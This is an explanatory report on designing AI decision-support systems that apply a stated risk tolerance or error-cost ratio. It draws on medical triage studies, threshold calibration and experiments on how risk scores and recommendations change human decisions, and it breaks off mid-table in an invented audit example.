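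A cautious default isn't neutral either, because it would lead the company to overpay on every house. A system that doesn't know the user's risk tolerance should therefore ask for it or show at what level of tolerance the advice changes.

An organization that wants risk neutrality, as a bank with thousands of small loans might, should choose it deliberately. If it inherits risk neutrality from the model, its attitude to risk may change with the model's next version.

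### A short test before deployment

The test below uses an even chance of $100,000 or nothing. The designer should decide beforehand how large an error is acceptable.

1. Set up the system as users will meet it, with the same model version, instructions and reasoning settings. Without stating a risk tolerance, ask it to recommend either the gamble or a sure payment. Vary the payment from $30,000 to $55,000 in steps of $2,500, and ask each version 20 times in fresh conversations, putting the gamble first in half of them. The payment at which the system recommends each option equally often is its default certainty equivalent. For a risk-neutral model, this is close to $50,000.

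2. Repeat the questions with a stated tolerance. The switch should move to about $38,000 for a ρ of $100,000 and about $43,800 for a ρ of $200,000. If it stays where it was, the model is ignoring the tolerance. As with people's answers, a small difference in the switch means a large one in ρ, so the designer should use smaller steps if that could change the advice.

3. Keep ρ at $100,000 and change the wording, the answer format and the user's age. The switch should stay put. Then divide the payoffs by ten, which should move it to about $4,900.

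4. Try realistic cases in which risk-neutral advice would be wrong for this user, and work out the right answers first. At least one should include an unlikely disaster. The version of the firm's project with a 1% chance of losing $1 million is suitable, because its average payoff is positive but an owner with a ρ of $200,000 should refuse it.

5. Count refusals and unclear answers separately, and check whether they depend on which option comes first.

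6. Run the test again whenever the model changes. A firm that moved from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 could have lost most of the caution in its advice without editing a line of its own code.

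## Writing the risk tolerance into the system

A test can show that a model ignores the decision-maker's risk tolerance, but the designer still has to make the system apply it. Some of the best evidence on how to do this comes from emergency triage, the task of judging how urgently a patient needs care. The error-cost ratio here is how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary visit to the emergency department.

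### A chatbot that missed half the emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service that answers the public's medical questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it on 60 cases written by clinicians (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They ran each case in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. The service had to choose one of four answers, from monitoring the problem at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

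Physicians considered 64 of the 960 versions clear emergencies. In 33 of them, ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead. The 64 versions cover only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The service missed no emergencies in a further 128 responses about classic cases such as stroke and meningitis. OpenAI told Pulse, a website for health professionals, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the service.

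The explanations for the asthma answers often mentioned the danger. One described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences. The answers could reflect poor medical judgment, or sound judgment combined with a high threshold for sending anyone to the emergency department. In the second case, more medical knowledge wouldn't help.

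### Asking for the probability and the decision separately

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reused the cases to tell these explanations apart. They excluded 384 versions in which the physicians weren't sure whether the patient needed emergency care, which left 576, including the 64 emergencies. They tested six models at three reasoning settings each. One was GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran ChatGPT Health at the time. For each version, they asked the model for the probability that the patient needed emergency care, without mentioning costs. In a separate conversation, they asked it whether the patient should go to the emergency department now, yes or no.

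ChatGPT Health had caught about 48% of the emergencies and unnecessarily sent about 10% of the other patients to emergency care. With no ratio stated, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the others. Yet all the models, including GPT-5-mini, ranked patients well. They gave a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency 95% to 99% of the time.

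When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary visits. They conclude that much of the reported problem came from how the model weighed these two errors, not from a lack of medical knowledge.

Which system is better also depends on how bad a missed emergency is compared with an unnecessary visit. ChatGPT Health missed 33 emergencies and sent about 51 people for unnecessary visits. A hypothetical second system misses two emergencies and sends 102 people unnecessarily. If a miss is five times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the errors add up to 216 units for ChatGPT Health and 112 for the second system. If the two errors are equally bad, the totals are 84 and 104. ChatGPT Health has the lower total only when a miss is less than about 1.6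 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Few people would set the ratio that low for an asthma attack, but that judgment can't be derived from the accuracy figures.

Yamin and colleagues give two caveats. The first is that a different threshold can't explain the whole gap, because ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would allow at the same false-alarm rate. The service may not have applied any single ratio consistently. (Lowering a threshold usually adds some false alarms, so the fact that GPT-5-mini improved without adding any suggests that the prompt also made its decisions more consistent.) The second is that nobody outside OpenAI can now reproduce the version of the service that was tested, because it is no longer available and OpenAI hasn't disclosed its instructions or safeguards.

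In the original results, ChatGPT Health also told 65% of patients who could safely stay at home to see a doctor, which a simple preference for saving resources doesn't explain. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the service favored the middle of the scale. A system with four possible answers has three boundaries between them, and each boundary needs its own ratio.

The answer format can also affect how many emergencies a model is scored as missing. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the four basic emergency cases to six other models. With the original prompt, the models missed 17%. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words, the models missed 50% if they could answer freely and 21% if they had to reply with one letter. The free answers typically told the patient to get seen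 the same day, and to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared. The scorers had to count that advice as "within 24 to 48 hours".

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) studied three small open models and could read a case's urgency from the model's internal activity equally well under both answer formats. The clearest differences between the formats appeared close to the point where the model chose its answer. This supports asking for the assessment and the decision separately. It also means that a trade-off measured with one model and prompt may change if either changes.

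### Recovering the ratio behind a model's decisions

If a model sends every patient whose stated probability is above 10% and nobody below it, it is acting as though a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm. The cutoff in real decisions is less sharp, so researchers fit a curve to them. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the method that the triage study later used.

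Let p be the model's stated probability, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. The expected costs are (1 − p)F for sending the patient and pM for not sending them. The method assumes that the model becomes more likely to send the patient as the difference between these costs grows:

ln(odds of sending the patient) = pM − (1 − p)F = −F + (M + F)p

This is a straight line in p, so a standard logistic regression of the decisions on the probabilities gives both costs. If the fitted line is −2 + 24p, then F is 2 and M is 22. The ratio of M to F is 11 to 1, and the threshold is 1/12, or about 8%. Only the ratio is meaningful, because the sizes of F and M also depend on how erratic the model's choices are.

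The method resembles the gamble tests in the previous section, but it uses the kind of case the system will handle. It also needs cases near the threshold. If a model sends everyone at 30% or above and nobody at 5% or below, and there are no cases in between, the ratio could be anything from 2.3 to 19.

In the triage study, the models' default ratios were moderately to strongly weighted toward avoiding missed emergencies. They varied by model and reasoning setting, so a hospital that changed the reasoning setting to save money might also change its risk tolerance. The recovered ratios, together with the stated probabilities, generally reproduced 80% to 100% of a model's decisions.

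Asking a model what ratio it uses is no substitute. In the earlier study of four models and four diagnostic tasks, the ratios the models reported matched only 24% to 60% of their decisions, while the recovered ratios matched 61% to 82%.

Miss rates alone can't reveal a model's ratio either. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency* compares newer models on questions about breathing problems.

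In that comparison, ChatGPT-5.5 gave advice that wasn't urgent enough in 8% of high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. Grok might have a higher threshold for recommending urgent care, or it might be worse at recognizing danger.

Poor calibration can also make a recovered ratio misleading, as in the factory example. If 30% of patients given a 10% probability of needing emergency care actually need it, a model that appears to use a ratio of 9 to 1 is in effect using about 2.3 to 1.

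### How well models follow a stated ratio

The triage researchers also gave each model seven ratios, from 1:100 (a false alarm is 100 times as bad as a miss) to 100:1, and compared each one with the ratio implied by the model's decisions. The GPT and DeepSeek models matched the stated ratios closely across most of the range when they could reason first, and GPT-5.4 did so even with minimal reasoning. When GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models answered without reasoning, their implied ratios hardly changed. Those of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 changed in the right direction but not enough, especially at the extremes. Stating the threshold itself, such as 0.09 in place of 10:1, gave similar results.

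A model can defeat a policy by responding too weakly to the ratio it is given. A clinic that asks for 100:1 wants to send anyone with a probability above about 1%. If the model behaves as though the ratio were 30:1, it would use a threshold of about 3% and leave patients with a 2% probability at home.

Weaker models can fail completely at following stated error costs. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested four older models on 768 patient records, using 11 ratios between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false alarm, and three wordings of the prompt. The models had to answer "high" or "low" risk without reasoning first. In only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording did a higher cost for misses push the answers toward "high" and a higher cost for false alarms push them toward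 "low". In many of the other combinations, the answers changed with the size of the number, regardless of which error it described. Both successes came from the larger models with the original wording, and both models failed when the researchers paraphrased it.

The triage results are a better guide to current models. But even GPT-5 with high reasoning moved away from the requested ratio in 12.5% of the settings in the earlier study by Yamin and colleagues. A designer who relies on the prompt should test several ratios in the exact wording the system will use, then state each one the other way round ("a false alarm is one-fifth as bad as a miss") to see whether the decisions stay the same.

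### Three patients under three ratios

Consider three patients whose probabilities of needing emergency care are 0.05, 0.12 and 0.40. The threshold is 1/(1 + ratio), so the correct decisions are:

| Probability | 5:1 (threshold 0.167) | 10:1 (threshold 0.091) | 20:1 (threshold 0.048) | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Don't send | Don't send | Send | 19 |
| 0.12 | Don't send | Send | Send | 7.3 |
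| 0.40 | Send | Send | Send | 1.5 |

The break-even ratio is (1 − p)/p, and anyone whose ratio is higher should send the patient. At 20:1, the options are nearly tied for the first patient, with an expected loss of 0.95 for sending and 1.00 for not sending. If the model's estimate of p fell from 0.05 to 0.04, the advice would change to not sending. The third patient should be sent under all three ratios, even if the estimate were half as high.

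A reviewer can also use the table to test the system, by entering each of the three probabilities with each of the three ratios and checking all nine answers. If the system gives the same answers at 5:1 and 20:1, it is not using the ratio.

### Prompt, outside threshold or training

The designer can state the ratio in the prompt, apply the threshold outside the model, or fine-tune the model (train it further on examples). Fine-tuning can teach a model one fixed ratio or teach it to follow whatever ratio the user states, and these two approaches have different risks.

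| Design | Where a reviewer finds the ratio | How to change it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| State it in the prompt | In the prompt | Edit the prompt | The model may follow it only partly |
| Apply a threshold outside the model | In the code or settings | Edit one number | The probabilities may be poorly calibrated |
| Train the model on one ratio | In the training data, if anyone kept it | Train again | Nobody may notice when the policy and the model no longer match |
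| Train the model to follow any stated ratio | In the prompt | Edit the prompt | The model may fail when the costs appear in an unfamiliar form |

A threshold kept outside the model is the easiest design to check. The model estimates the probability in a conversation that doesn't mention how bad each kind of error would be, and a line of code compares the estimate with the threshold. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) describes this arrangement for tasks such as blocking harmful messages, where a separate rule blocks any message whose score reaches the threshold. The hospital can change its policy without changing the model, and two patients with the same estimate always get the same advice.

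The arrangement is less suitable when a decision has many options or when the harm of a mistake differs between patients. An unnecessary trip to the emergency department is worse for someone who is frail and lives two hours away. The code could use a different ratio for such patients, but somebody would have to list the circumstances in advance. A capable model with the ratio in its prompt may account for a circumstance nobody listed, but this flexibility also makes its decisions harder to predict.

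A designer might try to combine the two by giving the model a probability and letting it decide. In the earlier study, this made the models' decisions much more consistent, with 85% to 100% matching a single set of costs. But the models, which could also defer the decision, then behaved as though deferring were more costly than before. Supplying a number that looks purely factual can therefore change the system's risk tolerance.

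The outside threshold is the best starting point for a yes/no decision with one ratio for everyone. If the decision is too varied for that, the designer can state the ratio in the prompt and still calculate the threshold in code, so that a person can review any case where the model's answer differs from the threshold result.

### Choosing the threshold on local cases

Most of the models in the triage study ranked patients well but were poorly calibrated. A fixed cost-based threshold can't guarantee error rates with such models, according to *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026).

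Yamin and colleagues suggest a remedy. Clinicians at a hospital review a modest number of local cases and state their ratio, and software finds the cut-off that gives the lowest total cost on those cases. Suppose the hospital has chosen 5:1 and reviewed 400 cases:

| Stated probability | Cases | Emergencies | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 200 | 4 | 2% |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| 30% | 60 | 36 | 60% |
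| 70% | 40 | 36 | 90% |

With the theoretical threshold of 17%, the hospital would send only the last two groups. It would miss 34 emergencies and send 28 people unnecessarily, for a total cost of 198 units. If it also sent the second group, it would miss four emergencies and send 98 people unnecessarily, for a total cost of 118. Sending everyone would cost 294. The best cut-off therefore lies between 3% and 10%, and the hospital might choose 5%.

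Like the 0.02 cut-off in the German credit example, the 5% doesn't express anyone's values, so the system should store it separately from the clinicians' ratio. Otherwise, someone who replaces the model with a well-calibrated one may keep the 5% and unknowingly raise the ratio from 5 to 19.

The sample has to include enough cases near the cut-off. If the second row had contained only ten cases, the hospital would have had about a 15% chance of finding one emergency or none, and so wrongly excluding the whole group. With 100 cases, the chance of that mistake is about 1 in 1,000. Near-copies of the same case don't count as separate evidence. The triage study's 64 emergencies came from only four written cases, so a cut-off that suits them might not suit a hospital's patients.

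The hospital should also check the chosen cut-off on cases it didn't use to set that cut-off, and repeat the work when the model or the patients change. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) makes a related comparison between a threshold kept from before the model was trained on feedback and one re-tuned for the new version. If a model ranks patients badly, no cut-off will separate the emergencies from the rest.

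### What small models get wrong

Some organizations need a small model that runs on their own computers, perhaps because they can't send their data outside. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested six such models from the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. They wrote 200 cases from 20 public datasets on subjects such as finance, medicine and education. In one case, a college must decide whether to help a student who has failed every course. Helping unnecessarily counts as a loss of 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out counts as a loss of 1,000, so the college should help if the probability of dropping out is above about 9%.

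The researchers first asked for the probability without mentioning any costs. They then presented the same facts with the costs and asked for both a probability and a decision. The costs do not affect how likely the student is to drop out, but when the models gave short answers, the stated probabilities shifted by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points after allowing for random variation. A shift from 5% to 25% would move a case across the threshold for a 5:1 ratio. The study measured the size of these shifts, not their direction. If a model raises its probability because a miss would be expensive, the system counts the decision-maker's caution twice, once in the probability and again in the threshold.

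Between a quarter and a half of the decisions also contradicted the probability the model had stated in the same answer. Step-by-step reasoning helped the more capable models, and three of the six then made such contradictory decisions only 5% to 8% of the time.

In another test, half the cases lacked one or both costs. The researchers replaced each missing cost with an irrelevant sentence of about the same length, such as one about how many minutes the help would take. They then asked the models which costs, if any, were missing. When the models answered briefly, they were right in 11% to 43% of cases. Always answering "nothing is missing" would have been right in 50%.

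Fine-tuning helped a great deal. The training examples paired each model's original probability with the decision it implied under the stated costs. After training with short answers, five of the six models correctly identified what was missing at least 93% of the time, and the smallest Gemma model did so 85% of the time. Models trained to apply the costs did about as well on new subjects as on familiar ones, but they did worse when the costs appeared in an unfamiliar form, such as a bet when the training had used insurance. When the researchers left every similar form out of training, 16% to 43% of decisions with short answers were still wrong.

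Training one model to do both jobs made its decisions worse, so the researchers split the work. The first model checks whether both costs are given, and if one is missing, it identifies which and stops. Complete cases go to a second model trained to reason through the costs. This two-stage system was right from start to finish in 88% to 99% of cases for five of the six models. For the smallest Gemma model, it did slightly worse than a single trained model. A decision counted as right if it matched the model's own probability, which could itself be wrong.

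Many systems can get the same protection more simply by making the ratio a required field on a form. Ordinary code can then detect a blank and calculate the threshold without error. A trained checker is more useful when people describe their priorities in their own words.

### When nobody has stated a ratio

For the patient with a probability of 0.12, the right advice at a ratio of 5:1 differs from the right advice at 10:1. If the system recommends either course without being given the ratio, its recommendation implicitly assumes one.

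This gives a rule for missing preferences. The designer first finds the range of ratios that the decision-maker might reasonably hold. If the break-even ratio lies outside that range, the system can make a recommendation, because every ratio in the range leads to the same choice. If it lies inside, the system should ask for the decision-maker's ratio. If nobody answers, it should give the probability and the break-even ratio but no recommendation. With a range of 5 to 20, the system can recommend sending the patient at 0.40 without asking, but has to ask about the other two. The same rule applies to money, as with the firm's owner whose risk tolerance, ρ, lay between $42,000 and $122,000.

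The rule limits how often a system may decline to advise. Without that limit, it can end up declining routinely. In the earlier study, some models deferred nearly every case in certain tasks when the prompt gave neither a probability nor any costs.

A missing fact is sometimes easier to supply than a missing preference. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that 60% of free-text triage answers made urgent care depend on information the model didn't have, such as a blood sugar reading. If a reading would change the patient's probability from 0.12 to either 0.02 or 0.60, the system should ask for it first. The break-even ratio would then be 49 or 0.7, and in either case every preference within the range would lead to the same decision.

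The strongest case against the rule is that giving no recommendation isn't neutral. A patient who gets no clear answer at midnight may stay in bed, which is also what the system would recommend if the ratio were very low. There may also be no time to ask questions. Yamin and colleagues therefore allow the system either to ask for a missing ratio or to apply a clearly stated default that puts safety first.

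For triage, the default is often better. At a probability of 0.12, wrongly sending someone whose ratio is 5 adds 0.28 to the expected loss, where an unnecessary visit counts as 1. Wrongly keeping home someone whose ratio is 20 adds 1.52. At a probability of 0.05, though, sending the patient could add as much as 0.70, while keeping them home could add at most 0.05, so the most cautious default isn't always best. Across all probabilities, using the midpoint of the range, 12.5 to 1, minimizes the most that a wrong choice could add. A hospital might still prefer 20 to 1, but it should know that among 1,000 patients with a probability of 0.05, this means 950 unnecessary visits to catch 50 emergencies.

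A declared default must also come from someone with the authority to set it. If a hospital's medical board chooses 20 to 1 and the system displays that choice to users, the hospital has set the risk tolerance in advance for everyone who can't set it at the time. Users don't have that protection if a software company chooses the number and mentions it only in a technical manual.

Some decisions have no obviously safe option. For the benefits agency, suspending a payment protects taxpayers but may leave an honest family without rent money. For the firm, declining every project avoids losses but gives up gains. There is usually time to ask the decision-maker in these cases, and when there is, the system should wait for an answer.

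## Presenting results and checking who sets the tolerance

A system can apply the approved ratio exactly, leave the final choice to a person, and still change how much risk that person accepts. The display can change how likely the person thinks a bad outcome is, which is usually the purpose of showing a forecast. It can also change how much weight the person gives that outcome, which amounts to a new risk tolerance that nobody approved. The final decisions alone aren't enough to tell which of the two happened.

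### How a risk score changed people's decisions

Green and Chen (2021) separated the two effects in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. They gave 2,140 US adults, not chosen for expertise, one of two government tasks. Some considered whether to detain defendants who might miss their trial or be arrested again. Others considered whether to reject home improvement loan applicants who might default. Both tasks also involved other aims, such as protecting liberty or helping people on low incomes.

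About half the participants saw a computer's estimate of the risk, with no recommendation. Within each half, three-quarters made the decisions and the rest only estimated the risk. Green and Chen used the estimators' average answers as a measure of the risk the deciders perceived. They used separate groups because estimating a risk could make someone pay more attention to it.

In the loan task, the score made people's risk estimates more accurate and lowered the average estimate from 38.5% to 24.3%. The rejection rate stayed at 22% to 23%, although the lower estimates should have reduced it. An applicant with a perceived risk of 30% had an 8.7% chance of rejection without the score and 18.8% with it. In simulations, better estimates alone would have cut the rejection rate from 22.2% to 14.9%. When the simulations also included the change in how people weighed risk, the rate was 23.2%.

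The fitted curves also imply a decision threshold, the perceived risk at which a typical participant rejects half the applicants. The threshold fell from about 69% to about 52% when participants had the score. They went from acting as though a default were less than half as bad as turning away a good borrower to acting as though it were almost as bad.

Another explanation is that people rejected roughly the riskiest fifth of applicants, however high or low the risk estimates were. The score lowered nearly everyone's estimated risk, so this habit would look like a lower threshold. Applicants lose out either way, because the lower estimates don't lead to fewer rejections.

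In the detention task, the score hardly moved the threshold (from about 46% to 45%), but it made decisions depend more steeply on risk. It reduced the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% and raised it by 8.7 points for one at 60%. In simulations, this change lowered detention rates for both Black and white defendants but widened the gap between them from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Some of the steepening may come from the method, because without a score, each decider's perception probably differs more from the average estimate, which flattens the curve. This effect can't explain the loan result, where rejections rose even at low perceived risks.

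Participants didn't seem to notice the change. Those who saw the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk, although they gave risk more weight in their own decisions. Asking users is therefore a poor way to find out whether a system has influenced them.

### When advice replaces "I don't know"

AI advice can also make people surer than they should be. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong, so participants who followed its advice couldn't be making sensible use of a reliable tool.

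In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. Financial incentives helped only a little. In a later experiment, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents and "I don't know" cost nothing. People without AI declined 41% of the questions and got 27% right, while people with AI declined 8% and got 16% right. These figures imply an average loss per question of about half a cent without AI and 6 cents with it. The pattern was similar when people were shown the advice without asking for it.

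These people were taking more bad gambles, but they had not necessarily become more willing to take risks. With these payoffs, a risk-neutral person should answer when more than 50% sure. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence with money at stake was 38 out of 100 without AI and 74 with it. Much of the change was therefore in how likely people thought they were to be right.

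The experiments don't show what happens when the advice is usually right, and questions about films are very different from questions about risk. Still, a similar effect could distort elicitation. An owner who would have answered "I'm not sure" to a question about a gamble might adopt whatever figure the AI suggests, and the system would then record a firm risk tolerance that the owner didn't have.

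### Professionals who disregarded the score

Experienced staff may hardly respond to a score. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analyzed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams decided whether to investigate 207 reports of child abuse or neglect. A random subset of the reports went to teams that could see a score from 1 to 20 predicting the risk that the child would be removed from home within two years. Those teams had instructions to discuss each report before looking at the score.

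The caseworkers moved on when the score agreed with them and usually explained it away when it didn't, for example by pointing out that it was based on the family's history and left out the current report. They disregarded scores in the middle of the range, and one caseworker said of a 12, "I don't know what that means." The researchers found no significant association between the scores and the decisions, and only two cases in which a score changed the outcome. Those scores were 16 and 20, and both changes were toward intervening.

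The screen also showed the percentage of children removed from home at each score. A team could have chosen the percentage that justified an investigation, but the researchers never saw one do so. Because nobody had set a threshold, a score of 12 couldn't help a team decide whether to investigate.

These results don't contradict Green and Chen's, because too much differed between the studies. The caseworkers were professionals, spent about 12 minutes on each report, had information that the score lacked and saw the score only after forming a view. Any of these differences might have protected their judgment. The study covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the teams knew researchers were recording them. Two changes in the same direction are too few to show that tolerance shifted, though a slight shift toward caution would be easy to miss in 207 cases.

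### Recommendations and blame

Bail hearings in Kentucky provide evidence from real decisions, made by judges who already had a prediction of whether each defendant would miss court or be arrested again. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to require money bail when the predicted risk was low or moderate. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compares these cases with high-risk ones, which got no such recommendation, before and after the change. Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some judges had probably ignored the predictions until the policy required judges to consider them. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the high-risk cutoff.

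The system calculated risk the same way as before, so better forecasts can't explain the effect. Albright attributes it to judges getting less of the blame if things go wrong after they follow a recommendation. But NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* reports on judges who overrode 12% of recommendations to release defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain them.

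McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, show how blame can move a threshold. In their model, a mistake feels worse to someone who made it against the system's advice. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, M the cost of a miss, and Δ the extra cost of a miss after ignoring advice to act. The threshold when the system recommends acting is then:

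p* = F / (F + M + Δ)

A nurse who considers a missed emergency five times as bad as an unnecessary visit to the emergency department has F = 1 and M = 5, so the threshold is 1/6, or 17%. Suppose the system recommends a visit, and the nurse expects the blame for overriding it to make a miss twice as bad. Then Δ is 5, the nurse acts as though the ratio were 10:1, and the threshold falls to 1/11, or 9%. If the system instead recommends keeping the patient at home, the nurse may fear blame for an unnecessary visit. If that blame makes a false alarm twice as bad, the threshold rises to 2/7, or 29%. The threshold changes with the system's recommendation even though the nurse's values stay the same.

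A hospital can reduce this effect without changing the software. If managers investigate only the overrides that end badly, staff learn that agreeing with the system is safer for them. Managers should also review cases in which someone followed wrong advice.

### Probabilities, categories and selective advice

Showing a probability instead of a recommendation removes the explicit advice, but Green and Chen's participants changed their decisions after seeing only a probability. People may also find probabilities hard to use. In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) asked 149 US loan specialists to decide on 50 real applications each, ten under each of five conditions. In three conditions, they saw only whether the AI's estimated chance of repayment was above or below a cut-off.

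| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| The probability | 70% |
| Above or below 30% | 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
| Above or below 70% | 67% |

The 50% cut-off also took about three seconds less per application than the probability. Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and following the AI 82% of the time, because in this experiment the specialists knew nothing useful that the AI didn't. Dreyfuss and Hoong cite a separate fact-checking study in which simplified categories did no better than full probabilities.

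The 50% cut-off did best partly because the specialists earned the same 10-cent bonus for correctly approving a loan as for correctly refusing one, which makes the two mistakes equally costly. A bank that considers a bad loan five times as costly as a lost customer should approve only applicants whose chance of repayment is above 83%. Copying the 50% display would encourage its staff to treat the two mistakes as equal. When the specialists could choose their own cut-off, many chose one above 50%. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that their training had taught them to pick out clearly good applicants. The preference may also have reflected their usual risk tolerance, which a fixed cut-off would hide.

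The advice can also focus on the cases where people need it. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) had 1,083 people decide whether to hire 25 invented applicants. Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm used only the applicant's personality type. All the engineering applicants were good, so participants needed no help with them, but the sales and communications applicants were harder to judge.

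A standard algorithm recommended whatever was best for all applicants of a given personality type. A second algorithm left the engineers out of its calculations, on the assumption that people would hire them anyway. This changed its advice on only one of the five types. Two other versions gave no recommendation for the types where people could do as well on their own.

| Advice | Correct decisions | Applicants hired |
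|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| Standard | 76.2% | 75.3% |
| Ignoring engineers | 81.6% | 66.9% |
| Standard, sometimes silent | 78.8% | 65.9% |
| Ignoring engineers, sometimes silent | 80.1% | 60.9% |

The algorithm that ignored engineers did best, although its lead over the silent version of the same algorithm was too small to distinguish from chance. It beat both unaided people and the standard algorithm acting alone, which would have been right 76% of the time. The advice also affected how often people took the risk of hiring. The share of applicants hired ranged from 61% to 75% across groups, although every group had the same applicants and the same bonus.

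A firm copying this design would need to know where its staff go wrong, which depends on how serious a bad hire is relative to a missed good one. This experiment counted the two as equally serious. Software that learns from staff "mistakes" on that basis would treat a manager's deliberate caution as an error to correct. The firm should therefore set this ratio before it decides which cases need advice.

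### Showing recommendations late

Another option is to have people commit to a choice before they see the AI's. Zhang (2025), in the thesis *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, found that lay people relied too much on AI recommendations when decisions were hard and after repeated use. Common explanations of the AI's reasoning didn't effectively prevent this. From studies of pilots diverting flights to other airports, Zhang concluded that AI should support each stage of the pilot's thinking and introduce any recommendation near the end. That conclusion comes from interviews and other qualitative work with experts, not from a measured improvement in their decisions.

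Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, point out that asking people for their own judgment first may not be enough. The AI still does its analysis separately, so they have to make sense of the result afterwards, perhaps while anchored on their first answer. The caseworkers' habit of explaining away unwelcome scores fits this description. Showing the loan specialists the AI's signal before rather than after the application made no systematic difference.

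Late advice hasn't been shown to improve decisions in general, but it leaves a record of what the person would have chosen alone. That record makes it much easier to check whether the system is changing their risk tolerance.

### Showing the break-even point

When the right choice depends on the decision-maker's risk tolerance, the system can show the value at which the advice changes. For the firm's project, the screen could read:

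> This deal offers equal chances of gaining $100,000 or losing $40,000. It is worth accepting if your risk tolerance is above about $71,000, but not if it is below. With a risk tolerance of about $71,000, you would just be willing to take an even chance of winning $68,000 or losing $34,000.

The last sentence uses Howard's question from the elicitation stage. An owner should accept the project if they would happily take that smaller gamble, and decline the project if they would refuse the gamble.

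A single break-even value could make the forecast look more certain than it is. The system should therefore show how the value changes if the chance of success is different:

| Chance of success | Accept if ρ is above |
|---|---|
| 40% | $132,000 |
| 45% | $93,000 |
| 50% | $71,000 |
| 55% | $57,000 |
| 60% | $48,000 |

An owner with a ρ of $80,000 should accept at a 50% chance but decline at 45%, so this owner needs a better forecast more than another discussion of risk. An owner with a ρ of $150,000 can accept at any chance in the table.

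The break-even display doesn't recommend anything, so it avoids the problem of blame for overriding advice. None of the experiments above tested it, though, and an owner who already likes the project may see the $71,000 break-even value and decide that their tolerance must be $75,000. The system should record the owner's tolerance before it shows the break-even value, and flag any later change. The display still relies on the exponential formula, so an owner who minds losses more than the formula allows should look at the two outcomes as well as the break-even value.

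### Auditing the tolerance

An organization can test whether any given display changes people's risk tolerance. For example, a clinic's nurses decide over the phone whether to send patients to the emergency department. The clinic's medical board has set the ratio at 5:1, which gives a threshold of 17%.

1. **Choose the cases.** The auditor collects past cases and removes the outcomes. Most should be fairly close to the threshold, with probabilities between about 4% and 30%.

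2. **Compare decisions with and without the system.** Several nurses decide each case, some with the system's output and some without it, in a random arrangement. No nurse sees the same case twice. If that isn't practical, the auditor can match pairs of similar cases and randomly choose which one of each pair gets the output.

3. **Measure beliefs separately.** Other nurses estimate the probability of an emergency, again with and without the output, as in Green and Chen's experiment. Otherwise, a nurse who sends more patients because the system raised their estimate of the danger would seem to have changed their risk tolerance.

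4. **Find the threshold.** The auditor fits a curve to each set of decisions, as researchers do when they recover a ratio from a model's choices, and finds the perceived probability at which nurses send half the patients.

5. **Compare both thresholds with the stated one.**

Here is an invented set of results, with 100 decisions behind each percentage:

| Perceived probability | Sent without the system | Sent with the system |
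|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 22% |
| 8% | 10% | 43% |
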